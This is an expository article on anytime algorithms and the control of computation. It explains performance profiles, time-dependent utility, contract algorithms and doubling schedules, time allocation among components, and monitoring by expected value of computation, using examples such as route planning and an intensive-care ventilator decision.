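# Anytime algorithms and the control of computation: when to stop and what to reason about

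## Why thinking time needs a decision of its own

An anytime algorithm can return an answer whenever someone stops it, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. Computer scientists developed such algorithms in the 1980s for tasks like planning and scheduling, where finding the best answer often takes more time than is available. Because an anytime algorithm always has an answer ready, an agent using one must decide how long to let it run. This decision is part of the control of computation, which deals with how an agent should allocate a limited amount of reasoning.

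A driver choosing a route faces the problem in a small form. The driver sits in a parked car with a map, due at an appointment across the city, and knows one route that takes 50 minutes. Studying the map will probably turn up something faster, but every minute of study moves the departure back by a minute. Suppose, with invented figures, that the search would go like this:

| Minutes spent on the map | Driving time of the best route so far | Minutes from now until arrival |
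|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 44 | 46 |
| 4 | 41 | 45 |
| 6 | 40 | 46 |

The route is still improving at the sixth minute, but the driver arrives earliest by leaving after the fourth, because the last two minutes of study save only one minute of driving. "Find the best route, then go" and "go at once" are therefore both bad rules here. The best time to leave depends on how quickly the search improves the route, as well as on the roads.

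Besides how long to think, the driver has to decide which calculation to do next. The driver could re-estimate the ring road with school traffic included, or start on a route through the centre that looks unpromising but might turn out well. Two drivers who both stop after four minutes can choose different routes because they did different calculations. The driver also has to decide which roads and obstacles to consider. A map that shows only main roads makes reasoning quicker, but if the fastest route uses a side street, the driver won't find it on that map, however long they think.

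Research on expert chess players found counterparts to all three decisions. Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked in psychology and computing, described this research in his 1976 paper *From substantive to procedural rationality*. He reported that experts search the tree of possible moves very selectively and seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they play. They recognise familiar patterns of pieces, which direct them to the features of the position that matter. They also set an aspiration for the position and stop searching once they find a move good enough to meet it.

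Reasoning about a problem is called object-level reasoning, and reasoning about how to conduct it is called meta-level reasoning. Adding up driving times is object-level work, while deciding to stop is meta-level work. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), picture the two levels as two machines, one of which carries out a sequence of computations under the control of the other. In a chess program, the object level expands positions in the game tree and passes the evaluations back to the current move, while the meta-level chooses which positions to expand. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) quotes Shlomo Zilberstein's definition, under which an agent is boundedly rational when it controls a given object-level method in the way that maximizes its actual performance.

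Meta-level reasoning takes time too. A driver who spends five minutes deciding to study the map, and then four minutes studying it, arrives after 50 minutes, no sooner than if they had taken the familiar route at once. Russell and Subramanian point out that the meta-level problem is often harder than the object-level problem it is meant to help solve. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz concluded that designers have to limit meta-level effort, since otherwise each layer of reasoning needs another above it. A usable control method therefore has to take little time to apply, which often means doing most of the computation before the problem arrives.

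### What a late answer is worth

Any such method needs a number for how good the current answer is, called the solution quality. The driver can use the driving time of the best route so far. However, raw figures like this are hard to compare across problems. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, give the example of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The shortest tour might be 100 units long in one instance and 250 in another, so a tour of 260 is close to perfect in the second and very poor in the first. Researchers therefore often divide the cost of the current answer by the cost of the best possible one. After two minutes the driver's ratio is 44/40, or 1.1. But the driver does not yet know that the best possible time is 40, so the ratio is more useful for comparing methods afterwards than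 for deciding whether to stop.

Quality alone cannot say when to stop, because more time nearly always means more quality. What the driver needs is a time-dependent utility, written U(q,t): the worth of an answer of quality q delivered at time t. In many cases it has a simple form that Hansen and Zilberstein call time-separable:

U(q,t) = U_I(q) − U_C(t)

Here U_I(q) is the intrinsic value of the answer, or what it would be worth if finding it had taken no time, and U_C(t) is the cost of the time spent. If the driver measures intrinsic value in minutes saved over the familiar 50-minute route, the values for the four rows of the table are 0, 6, 9 and 10. The cost of time is 0, 2, 4 and 6. The differences are 0, 4, 5 and 4, and the largest is at four minutes.

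The separable form lets the driver compare the gain from a little more thinking with the delay it causes. Thinking for four minutes instead of two saves three minutes of driving for two minutes of delay, but thinking for six instead of four saves only one minute for the same delay. To make this comparison in advance, the driver would need an estimate of how quality grows with thinking time, called a performance profile. The value of a computation is its expected gain minus the loss from the delay.

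Separability assumes that a minute of delay does the same harm whatever answer the driver already has. This assumption can fail. Suppose the driver cares only about catching a ferry that leaves at minute 47. If she has a 44-minute route at minute two, she will catch the ferry by leaving at once but miss it if she waits two more minutes. If she has a 40-minute route instead, the same wait does no harm, so the harm from delay can't be written as a function of time alone.

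Horvitz described an intensive care case in which the separable form also fails. An automated system watches a patient whose respiratory symptoms are changing fast, and it must decide whether to start a costly treatment. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition given the symptoms, which further computation estimates more precisely. Horvitz supposed that a physician had described the effect of waiting as a factor that multiplies the value of the answer and falls from one towards zero as time passes. Delay therefore takes more from a valuable answer than from a nearly worthless one. The resulting net value rises to a peak and then declines while the precision is still improving. Horvitz sketched these curves to illustrate the trade-off, and they are not based on measurements from a ward.

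### The problem and its representation

The table treats driving times as certain, but real ones are uncertain. A problem of acting under uncertainty is usually written as a *Markov decision process*, which has four parts. *States* are the situations the agent can be in, such as being at a particular junction with the bridge open. *Actions* are the choices available in each state, such as turning left. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state after a given action in a given state. *Rewards* are numbers for how good or bad each step is, which for the driver could be minus the minutes the step takes. "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier.

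A solution to a Markov decision process is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Suppose the ring road takes 25 minutes when it is clear, which happens eight times in ten, and 50 minutes when it is jammed. Its expected time is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 50 = 30 minutes. If the way through the centre always takes 32 minutes, the ring road is the better choice for a driver who knows nothing more. If the radio reports the traffic before the driver reaches the turning, the state can include the report, and the best policy is to take the centre when there is a jam and the ring road otherwise.

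All of this assumes that someone has already chosen the states and actions. They are part of the representation, the description of the problem's objects, states, actions and effects that the reasoning works on. A driver who leaves traffic jams out of the representation will estimate 25 minutes for the ring road, then calculate correctly from an estimate that ignores them. But each yes-or-no fact the driver adds to the state, such as whether the bridge is open or whether there are roadworks by the station, can double the number of states, and ten such facts can multiply it by 1,024. A construal is a simplified representation that keeps only some parts of the full problem, which saves work in every later calculation.

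People can also disagree because they represent the same thing differently. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a 1934–35 field study of playgrounds in Milwaukee that the school board and the public works department ran together. The two agency heads seemed to agree on the programme's aims, yet they argued continually over how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The public works administrator saw a playground as a physical facility, a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance. Neither could calculate what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, and their rough ideas about it were incompatible. More time to think would probably not have helped either of them while those descriptions stayed fixed.

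In the same lecture, Simon described two ways to make decisions with limited computation. A decision maker can simplify the world until its optimum becomes computable, or keep a more realistic description and accept a merely satisfactory answer. He held that neither approach is better in general. His example of simplifying was a factory that uses stocks of goods to smooth production when orders fluctuate. Solving the exact problem can require too much computation. If all costs are assumed to be quadratic, the best decision rule is linear and needs only the expected value of future sales, not their full probability distribution. Although this rule is optimal for the simplified factory, it is at best satisfactory for the real one.

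The better approach can depend on urgency, as a second part of Horvitz's intensive-care case illustrates. The system can estimate the probability by random sampling, or it can use a method that analyzes the most important dependencies between propositions early and may leave others out. Horvitz supposed that the selective method gains precision faster at first and more slowly later. Sampling then has the higher peak value while the patient can wait, but the selective method has the higher peak value once signs of poor oxygenation appear and delay becomes more harmful. So a change in urgency alone can alter how much of the problem is worth representing. Horvitz treated this choice as part of problem formulation, which he listed as a separate component of reasoning. He noted that no formal theory of it existed and that the axioms of probability and utility don't specify which propositions to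 include or at what level of detail.

### Where the idea came from

Those axioms also leave out the resources that thinking uses. The statistician Leonard Savage described the problem in a 1967 paper, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. To comply fully with the theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for this and suspected, but could not prove, that any attempt would end in paradox.

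Simon had raised the matter earlier, in 1947, as had the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. In his best-known formulation, Simon asks for "the least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs." Its date is uncertain. Hansen and Zilberstein give 1958, while Russell and Subramanian give 1976 and cite Simon's *On How to Decide What to Do*, which the *Bell Journal of Economics* published in 1978. The 1970s look more likely. In 1971, Good distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after taking the costs of deliberation into account.

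Simon himself doubted that people could carry out this optimisation. In 1956 he had shown that a house seller's search can be set up to stop where its cost equals its marginal return. But the seller would have to estimate those costs and returns in a situation already too complex to work through. His alternative was satisficing: set a level of aspiration, take the first option that reaches it, and let the level rise or fall with experience. This stopping rule needs very little calculation. Russell and Subramanian complain that satisficing never grew into a general account of how a limited agent should be designed. They also object to the net-of-costs ideal, at least when it applies to one decision at a time, because finding the ideal sequence of computations may itself take an enormous amount of computation. They propose that designers look for the best program a given machine can run.

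By the mid-1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence were turning these ideas into working methods. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithms", and Horvitz developed what he called "flexible computation". Hansen and Zilberstein regard the two models as essentially identical. Horvitz complained that theorists of computation had concentrated on how long an algorithm takes to finish, as though a result had full value once complete and none before. For many problems a partial result has some value, and the useful question is how good an answer the algorithm can produce in the available time. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that an algorithm that offers partial results still does not meet Simon's demand by itself, because something has to determine how long it runs.

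## Anytime algorithms and running times fixed in advance

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, explained the need for anytime algorithms with the example of a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects come out from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but the time available depends on the speed of the belt and on how many other objects are waiting. A classifier with a fixed running time would be too slow when many objects are waiting and would leave time unused when there are few.

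Dean and Boddy therefore asked for algorithms that a controller can suspend and resume with negligible overhead. The algorithms should also give some answer whenever the controller ends them, and the answers should improve "in some well-behaved manner as a function of time."

Under a loose definition, almost any algorithm is an anytime algorithm. *Approximation Algorithms for Planning and Control* (Boddy and Dean, about 1990) describes how to make an algorithm qualify by running it inside a second program, which returns a default answer until the algorithm finishes and the real answer afterwards. Quality then rises only once, so a controller that stops the algorithm before it finishes gains nothing from the time it ran. An anytime algorithm is useful when its answers improve in many steps and someone can predict roughly how fast.

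### Improving a tour by swapping roads

Randomized tour improvement, a method for the travelling salesman problem, works in many small steps. It starts from any tour that visits all the cities and repeatedly tries to shorten it by exchanging two of its roads. Suppose the tour visits cities a, b, c, d, e and f in that order and then returns to a. The algorithm picks two roads at random, say the one from c to d and the one from f back to a. Removing them leaves two pieces, a–b–c and d–e–f. The only other way to join the pieces into a single tour is to connect c to f and d to a, which gives the order a, b, c, f, e, d and back to a. The algorithm accepts the new tour only if

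cost(c,f) + cost(d,a) < cost(c,d) + cost(f,a)

Replacing two roads of 7 and 8 units with two of 4 and 5 shortens the tour by 6 units. If every road is the same length in both directions, the rest of the tour keeps its length, so checking a replacement requires only four road lengths, however many cities there are. Whenever someone interrupts the algorithm, it returns the current tour.

More time does not always lead to the shortest tour. Boddy and Dean describe a version called 2-OPT that runs until no exchange of two roads improves the tour. In experiments, its final tours were on average within about 8% of the optimal length. Once it stops, more time can help only if the algorithm starts again from another tour or tries more complicated exchanges.

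### Seven desirable properties

Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, lists seven properties that make an anytime algorithm easier to control. One is measurable quality, which means that someone can determine precisely how good an answer is. For a tour, the measure could be the ratio of its length to the shortest possible length. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) also considers the level of detail in an answer and the degree of certainty that it is correct. For example, a randomized test for prime numbers gains certainty with each trial. If a composite number has at least an even chance of failing each trial, the chance that it passes ten independent trials is less than one in a thousand. Without a measure of quality, nobody can collect statistics on how the algorithm's answers improve,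 so a controller has no basis for choosing a running time.

Quality is recognizable if a controller can determine it quickly while the algorithm is running. The tour ratio is not recognizable, since it depends on the unknown shortest tour. A controller can still use statistics from past runs to choose a running time in advance, but it can't detect whether the present run is going better or worse than usual.

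An algorithm is monotonic if the quality of its answer never falls as running time increases or as the quality of the input improves. Tour improvement is monotonic in time because it accepts only shorter tours. Other search methods pass through worse answers on the way to better ones. They can restore monotonicity by storing the best answer so far, which requires a way to compare answers at run time. Without monotonicity, more time can leave an agent with a worse answer even if the delay itself does no harm, as sometimes happens when language models reason for longer.

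An algorithm is consistent if similar amounts of time lead to similar quality. If half the runs reach a good answer in one minute and the other half need ten, a fixed running time of five minutes wastes four minutes in half the cases and stops too soon in the rest.

An algorithm with diminishing returns makes its largest gains early. If each further minute of delay also does at least as much harm as the one before, a controller can stop as soon as the next minute's gain wouldn't outweigh the harm, because no later minute will be worth more. If quality stays flat for a while and then jumps, a controller following this rule stops before the jump. Diminishing returns also help a controller divide time among several tasks. Dean and Boddy give each small slice of processor time to whichever predicted event gains most from it, subject to the events' deadlines. With small enough slices, the resulting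 schedule is as close to the best one as the designer likes. This method would fail for tasks that improve in one step, because only the last slice improves the result.

The last two properties, interruptibility and preemptability, are easy to confuse. Interruptibility means the algorithm gives an answer when someone stops it without warning. If an algorithm isn't interruptible, the controller has to commit to a running time at the start. Preemptability means the controller can suspend the algorithm and resume it later with little overhead. A program might return a good answer when stopped but not save its progress, so it has to start again when resumed. The conveyor robot would then lose work whenever it turned to a more urgent object. Tour improvement has both properties, because its current tour is both an answer and all it needs to continue. But it can't stop halfway through an exchange,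 when the roads don't form a tour. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, recommend making the basic step small and returning the result of the last completed step.

### Anytime A* search

Another example starts from A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. A* builds up partial routes from the starting point. For each one it adds g, the length so far, to h, an estimate of the length remaining, then selects the route with the smallest sum and extends it. If h never overestimates, the first complete route that A* selects is the shortest. But A* may have no complete route to return until then.

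Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a number w greater than one and ranks routes by g + w × h. Suppose one partial route has taken 10 minutes and has an estimated 25 to go, while another has taken 20 and has an estimated 16 to go. Ordinary A* compares 35 with 36 and extends the first route. With w = 2 the scores are 60 and 52, so the search extends the second, which seems closer to the destination. Weighted A* usually finds a complete route sooner, but that route may not be the best one.

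Anytime weighted A* keeps searching after it finds a complete route. It stores the fastest route so far and replaces it when it finds a faster one, so its answers never get worse. The unweighted sums, g + h, also give an upper limit on how much time further search can take off the route. If the current route takes 44 minutes and the smallest sum among the unexplored routes is 39, further search can save at most 5 minutes. The current route is optimal once no unexplored route has a smaller sum. The controller therefore has a guarantee about the route's quality, even though it doesn't know the exact quality. Tour improvement by itself provides no such guarantee. A related method, Anytime Repairing A*, begins with a large weight and lowers it in stages, reusing work from the earlier searches.

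### Performance profiles

The simplest kind of performance profile, an expected profile, gives the average quality for each running time. A probabilistic profile gives the whole distribution, written Pr(q|t), the probability of an answer of quality q after running for time t. The expected profile follows from it:

Q(t) = Σ q × Pr(q|t), summed over all quality levels q

A conditional profile also accounts for the quality of the input, which matters when one algorithm works on the output of another. A dynamic profile is used to monitor a run and predicts further improvement based on the quality already reached.

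Researchers usually build profiles by running the algorithm many times. For randomized tour improvement, Zilberstein used randomly generated problems with 50 cities and recorded the quality reached after different running times. Each run gives a different curve because the cities and the random exchanges differ, and the profile summarises all the curves. This profile may be a poor guide to problems with 500 cities. Greenwald and Zilberstein suggest grouping reasonably similar problems before building profiles, or adding problem size as another dimension.

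Grass and Zilberstein (1995), in *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools*, show the procedure in detail for an anytime version of quicksort, a common sorting method. Each step divides part of the list into items larger and smaller than a chosen value. They measure quality as the percentage of neighbouring items in the right order, so a shuffled list scores about 50 and a sorted one 100. Their program first estimated how long sorting takes, then sorted 200 lists of 200 items each, recording the quality at regular intervals. It stored the results as counts in a table with 20 points in time and 20 quality levels. The counts for any one time give a distribution of quality, which the program can reduce to an average if the controller uses only that.

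An expected profile gives only average quality, which sometimes isn't enough. Suppose one route planner always produces a 40-minute route, while another is equally likely to produce a 30-minute or a 50-minute route. Both have an expected driving time of 40 minutes, but a driver who has to catch a ferry in 42 minutes will always make it with the first planner and only half the time with the second.

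### Algorithms that need a time limit

Some algorithms give better answers when they have more time, but their running time must be set in advance. Zilberstein and Stuart Russell called these contract algorithms, to distinguish them from interruptible ones. A contract algorithm organises its work around the set time and may have nothing useful to return if someone stops it earlier. In *Contract Scheduling with Predictions*, Angelopoulos and Kamali give the example of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of smaller problems and may yield no answer until the table is complete. A designer can turn this into a contract algorithm by choosing a coarser table when time is short. Greenwald and Zilberstein suggest doing this for Markov decision processes, by dividing the states into few enough groups that the calculation finishes by the deadline.

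Contract algorithms are often easier to write and maintain than interruptible ones, but in many applications nobody knows the deadline. A simple way to make any contract algorithm interruptible is to run it repeatedly, doubling the time limit each time, and to return the result of the longest completed run when the interruption comes. With time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the runs finish at times 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31.

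The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, because everything spent on that run is lost:

| Interruption just before time | Longest completed run | Time elapsed ÷ length of that run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

If someone had announced the deadline of 15 at the start, a single run could have used all 15 units. Without that information, the best available answer comes from a run of 4 units. The ratio in the last column approaches 4 but never reaches it. Researchers call this worst-case limit the acceleration ratio, because a computer four times as fast would make up for not knowing the deadline.

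Doubling is the best growth rate. Angelopoulos and Kamali report that if each run is a times as long as the one before, the worst-case ratio is a²/(a − 1), which is 4.5 for a = 1.5, 4 for a = 2 and 4.5 for a = 3. With slow growth the algorithm repeats too much work, and with fast growth it risks losing a very long unfinished run. No other pattern of lengths does better than doubling. Greenwald and Zilberstein credit the first proof of this to a 1999 paper by Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of 4.

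The factor of 4 is the worst case, and the usual loss is smaller. An interruption just after the run of 8 finishes, at time 15, gives a ratio of 15/8, slightly less than 2. For later runs, the ratio varies between about 2 and 4, depending on when the interruption comes. In 1993 a researcher named Pos built contract and interruptible versions of a system for diagnosing faulty components, and Zilberstein reports that the interruptible version was slower by a factor of about 2. The analysis assumes that each run starts from scratch. An algorithm that can reuse earlier results, as Anytime Repairing A* does, should lose less.

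Partial information about the deadline can also improve the schedule. Angelopoulos and Kamali consider a medical system whose users will probably consult it shortly before a scheduled operation. The scheduler can then shift the doubling sequence so that a long run finishes just before the expected consultation. They also analyse predictions made up of answers to yes-or-no questions about when the interruption will come. If the scheduler must still guarantee a ratio of 4 when the answers are wrong, the best ratio it can achieve with n correct answers is 2 raised to the power 1 + 1/2ⁿ. One correct answer lowers the ratio from 4 to about 2.83, and two lower it to about 2.38. However, if a run is due to finish exactly at the predicted time and the interruption comes a moment early, the system loses that whole run.

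### Choosing the time in advance

Given a performance profile and a time-dependent utility, a controller can choose the running time before the algorithm starts. Hansen and Zilberstein call this fixed allocation and define the best choice as

t* = the t that maximises Σ Pr(q|t) × U(q,t), summed over all quality levels q

For each possible running time, the controller averages the utility of the answers it might get, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the time with the highest average.

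Take an algorithm with the expected profile Q(t) = 1 − e^(−0.5t), where t is in minutes. Quality starts at 0 and approaches 1, and each minute closes about 39% of the remaining gap. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 100 points and each minute costs 10, so that U = 100Q − 10t. Utility is linear in quality here, so the expected profile contains all the information the controller needs. After t minutes, quality is adding 50e^(−0.5t) points per minute. The best time to stop is when this rate has fallen to the cost of a minute:

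50e^(−0.5t) = 10, so e^(−0.5t) = 0.2 and t = 2 ln 5 ≈ 3.2 minutes

Quality is then 0.8, and the net utility is 80 − 32.2, about 47.8. Stopping after two minutes gives about 43.2, and stopping after five gives about 41.8. If each minute subtracts 20 points instead of 10, the best stopping time falls to about 1.8 minutes. If each minute subtracts 50 or more, the agent should act at once on the answer it already has.

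Utility is also fairly insensitive to the choice of running time in this example. If the algorithm improves at half the expected rate, running it for the planned 3.2 minutes gives a utility of about 23.1, compared with 23.3 for the best possible running time. The slower algorithm is much less useful, but a better stopping time would have recovered almost none of the loss. An error of this size matters more when there is a hard deadline or when the algorithm improves in sudden jumps.

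Zilberstein proved that fixing the running time in advance is optimal when the system has a fixed performance profile and the domain has what he calls predictable utility. Utility is predictable if the agent can work out from the current state what an answer of any given quality will be worth at any future time. His proof, which he calls "rather trivial," is that the agent has all the relevant information at the start, so the time that looks best then still looks best later. Strictly, the proof requires a deterministic profile. If the profile gives only a range of possible qualities, an agent that checks its answer after one minute may find it much better or worse than average, and may do better by revising its plan.

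Utility can be predictable even when much of the world is not. In Zilberstein's example of traffic on a road, if the value of an answer depends only on the density of the traffic, the agent needs to predict only that density, not the position and speed of every vehicle. Utility is also predictable if nothing relevant changes while the agent thinks, or if changes follow a known rule, as when objects move at constant speeds. Zilberstein's examples of unpredictable domains are intensive care, stock trading and driving on a highway. In these, events can change the value of an answer at any moment, and an agent that has committed to a contract can't respond until the contract ends.

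### Dividing time among several algorithms

Many systems consist of several anytime algorithms that share one time budget. Zilberstein describes a speech recogniser that classifies the speaker's gender and accent, suggests possible sentences and then checks which make linguistic sense. Working out the best way to divide every possible budget among the parts is called compilation, and a designer can do it before the system goes into use.

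In a simple case there are two algorithms with the profiles 1 − e^(−λ₁x) and 1 − e^(−λ₂(t−x)), where t is the total time, x is the share of the first algorithm, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the speed of improvement. If the quality of the whole is the sum of the two qualities, the best division makes the last moment equally productive in both. Solving for x gives Zilberstein's formula:

x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

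With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, the faster algorithm gets about 0.8 minutes of a one-minute budget and the slower one gets 0.2. The faster algorithm gets only 1.8 minutes of a four-minute budget, because it has already made most of its gains and the slower one can still improve more. For budgets under about 0.7 minutes, the faster algorithm should get all the time.

The answer changes if both parts must succeed. Greenwald and Zilberstein consider a patient whose recovery requires a correct diagnosis and then an effective treatment plan, so the overall quality is the product of two probabilities. They assume that each probability rises linearly with time. If both start from zero, the best schedule gives each part half the time. Speeding up either part, by any amount, improves the result but doesn't change the best schedule.

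These examples also show why a compiled system is normally a contract algorithm even if its parts are interruptible. The best four-minute schedule spends 1.8 minutes on the faster algorithm before starting the slower one. If it is interrupted after one minute, the slower algorithm hasn't run, although the best one-minute schedule would have given it some time. A designer who needs an interruptible system can build the contract version and then apply the doubling method.

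Real profiles seldom have convenient formulas, so designers usually search for the best division of time numerically. In an example from Grass and Zilberstein, two algorithms share two seconds. Their program first tries divisions in steps of a tenth of a second, and the best is 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. It then tries finer steps between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds for the first algorithm and gets 0.54 and 1.46. This is much quicker than trying every fine step, but it can miss the best division if that lies in a narrow peak between the coarse steps.

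Larger systems are much harder to schedule. There are more than four trillion ways to divide 100 units of time among ten algorithms. A shortcut could make it unnecessary to check them all, but Zilberstein proved that the general compilation problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists think none exists. He proved this by relating compilation to a knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items into a limited space and may pack certain items only together with others. The problem is NP-complete "in the strong sense," which means it stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small.

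Local compilation avoids the difficulty for many systems. It starts with the algorithms that receive only outside input and works towards the final output. At each step it takes one algorithm and those that feed directly into it, finds the best way to divide every total time among them, and stores the results as a single profile. The next step can then treat the group as one algorithm. Zilberstein showed that this method gives the best overall schedule if the system is a tree, with no part feeding into more than one other, and if better input always leads to better output. If the number of inputs to each part is also limited, the work grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

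The tree condition is the most restrictive of these. Suppose a robot cleans up a camera image once and then uses it both to detect obstacles and to read signs. Time spent on the image improves both results, so the robot can't choose the best schedule for obstacle detection without considering sign reading. Greenwald and Zilberstein describe approximate methods for such cases. One starts as if each branch had its own copy of the shared step, then moves time between the copies until only one has any time assigned to it. These methods are efficient but don't guarantee the best schedule.

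When output quality is uncertain, its average can also mislead. Suppose a route planner needs a map of quality 0.8 or better, and the mapping program produces maps of quality 0 or 1 with equal probability. The planner succeeds half the time, but judging by the average map quality of 0.5, it would always fail. Greenwald and Zilberstein note that local compilation with probabilistic profiles is still optimal if output quality depends linearly on input quality, which is not true of this planner.

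Zilberstein tested compilation on a simulated robot that divided its time between a vision program and a route planner. The planner began with a rough route and worked out parts of it in more detail as time allowed. By Zilberstein's figure, it produced routes about 10% longer than the best ones in about 30% of the time a standard search took to finish. Most of that saving came from planning roughly at first, so it does not show how much the robot gained from dividing its time well.

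Boddy and Dean's robot courier has to divide its time between choosing the order of its deliveries and planning a path for each leg of the trip. It has to choose the order first, but the value of doing so depends on how much path planning will later save, which depends on distances that the robot doesn't yet have. So it makes its first division by assuming that all the legs are equally long. Once it has improved the order, it uses the actual distances to divide the remaining time among the legs, and it can plan the later ones while travelling.

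## Watching progress and deciding when to stop

A running time fixed in advance works poorly for an algorithm whose progress varies widely from run to run. The controller can often do better by checking the answer while the algorithm runs, which researchers call monitoring.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a check can be worth. An algorithm produces answers at three levels of quality, worth 50, 52 and 100 points. It starts with an answer at level 1 and has time for at most two steps. Each step costs 5 points and has an even chance of raising the answer by one level. Otherwise the answer stays as it was. If the controller commits to both steps, there are four equally likely outcomes:

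| Level after the first step | Level after the second step | Worth of the answer | Worth minus the cost of both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 2 | 52 | 42 |
| 2 | 2 | 52 | 42 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 90 |

Running for two steps gives an average net result of 53.5 points. Stopping immediately gives 50 and running for one step gives an average of 46, so two steps is the best running time the controller can fix in advance.

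However, the second step is not worth running when the first one fails, because from level 1 it can add at most 2 points and running it subtracts 5. A controller that checked the answer after a failed first step would stop with 50 − 5 = 45 points, while the fixed plan would continue and average 41. The check gains 4 points in half of all runs and makes no difference in the others, so it raises the average from 53.5 to 55.5. A controller should therefore run the check if doing so subtracts no more than 2 points.

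### What one more step is worth

To decide whether to continue, the controller needs to estimate the value of more computation. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines the expected value of computation as the net change in utility an agent can expect from devoting more resources to reasoning. The agent should stop when this value is zero or negative for every amount of further computation it could do.

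Their example, like Horvitz's earlier one, is set in intensive care. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and an automated assistant has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is put on the ventilator without needing it, it may take a long time to wean her off, and a long hospital stay puts her at risk of pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and isn't treated at once, she may have a cardiac arrest. The assistant estimates the probability of respiratory failure from a network of 37 linked medical variables, and recommends the ventilator if the probability is above a threshold.

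The threshold depends on the utilities of the four possible outcomes. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, gives a set of sample values for this decision. Treating a patient in respiratory failure has a utility of 0.25, and leaving her untreated has a utility of 0.02. If she is not in failure, a needless ventilator has a utility of 0.65 and leaving her alone has a utility of 1. The two actions are equally good when the probability of failure, p, satisfies

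0.25p + 0.65(1 − p) = 0.02p + 1 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.60

Suppose the assistant knows that a complete calculation would put the probability somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. It would recommend the ventilator anywhere in that range, so a more precise figure has no value. If the range is 0.5 to 0.8, the midpoint of 0.65 favours the ventilator, but more calculation could put the figure below 0.60 and change the recommendation. If every figure in the range is equally likely, an exact answer that arrived instantly would raise expected utility by only about 0.01. Horvitz and his colleagues call this gain the expected value of perfect computation. Real computation is worth less because it takes time and usually leaves some uncertainty.

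Their assistant used an algorithm called bounded conditioning, which divides the calculation into many subproblems and solves the most probable ones first. Each solution narrows the range in which the final probability must lie. In a typical case, the width of the range halved about every 36 seconds on the computer they used. The controller could therefore predict how narrow the range would be after more work, but not where it would lie, so it averaged over the possible positions.

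Horvitz built these ideas into a program called Protos, which estimated the value of solving each subproblem before starting it and continued only if the value was positive. In one run on the intensive-care network, the range had moved entirely to one side of the threshold after six of the 108 subproblems. Solving the remaining 102 would have made the probability more precise without changing the decision. The threshold rose during the run because delay reduced the benefit of treatment.

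For anytime algorithms in general, Hansen and Zilberstein's *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* bases the estimate on a dynamic performance profile, Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt). This is the probability that an algorithm whose current answer has quality q_i will have one of quality q_j after running for a further time Δt. A designer can estimate it from records of past runs by counting how often runs that had quality q_i had quality q_j Δt later. In the three-level example, Pr(2 | 1, one step) is 0.5, and Pr(3 | 1, two steps) is 0.25 because both steps have to succeed.

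With this profile, the controller can make what is known as a myopic estimate of the value of computation, which assumes that it will stop after one more step:

myopic estimate = Σ Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) × U(q_j, t + Δt) − U(q_i, t), summed over all quality levels q_j

The myopic rule is to continue while this estimate is positive. It takes very little calculation and responds to the progress of the current run. But at the start of the three-level example the estimate is

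0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 52 − 5 − 50 = −4

The rule therefore stops immediately with 50 points, although even a controller that never checks can get 53.5. The myopic estimate leaves out the main benefit of reaching level 2, which is the chance to continue to level 3.

### When one step ahead is far enough

Hansen and Zilberstein show that the myopic rule is optimal if utility is time-separable, checks are free, and the quality of the answer never falls during the run. The expected gain in intrinsic value from another step must also never increase as quality rises, and the cost of another step must never decrease as time passes.

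The proof has to show that the rule is right both to continue and to stop. If the myopic estimate is positive, taking one step and then stopping is better on average than stopping now, so the controller should not stop. If the estimate is zero or negative, the expected gain from the next step is no larger than the loss from the delay. Any later step would start from an answer at least as good and at a later time, so its expected gain would be no larger and the loss from its delay would be no smaller. The expected result of any plan to continue is the sum of the expected net gains from its steps, and none of these is positive, so the controller can't do better by continuing.

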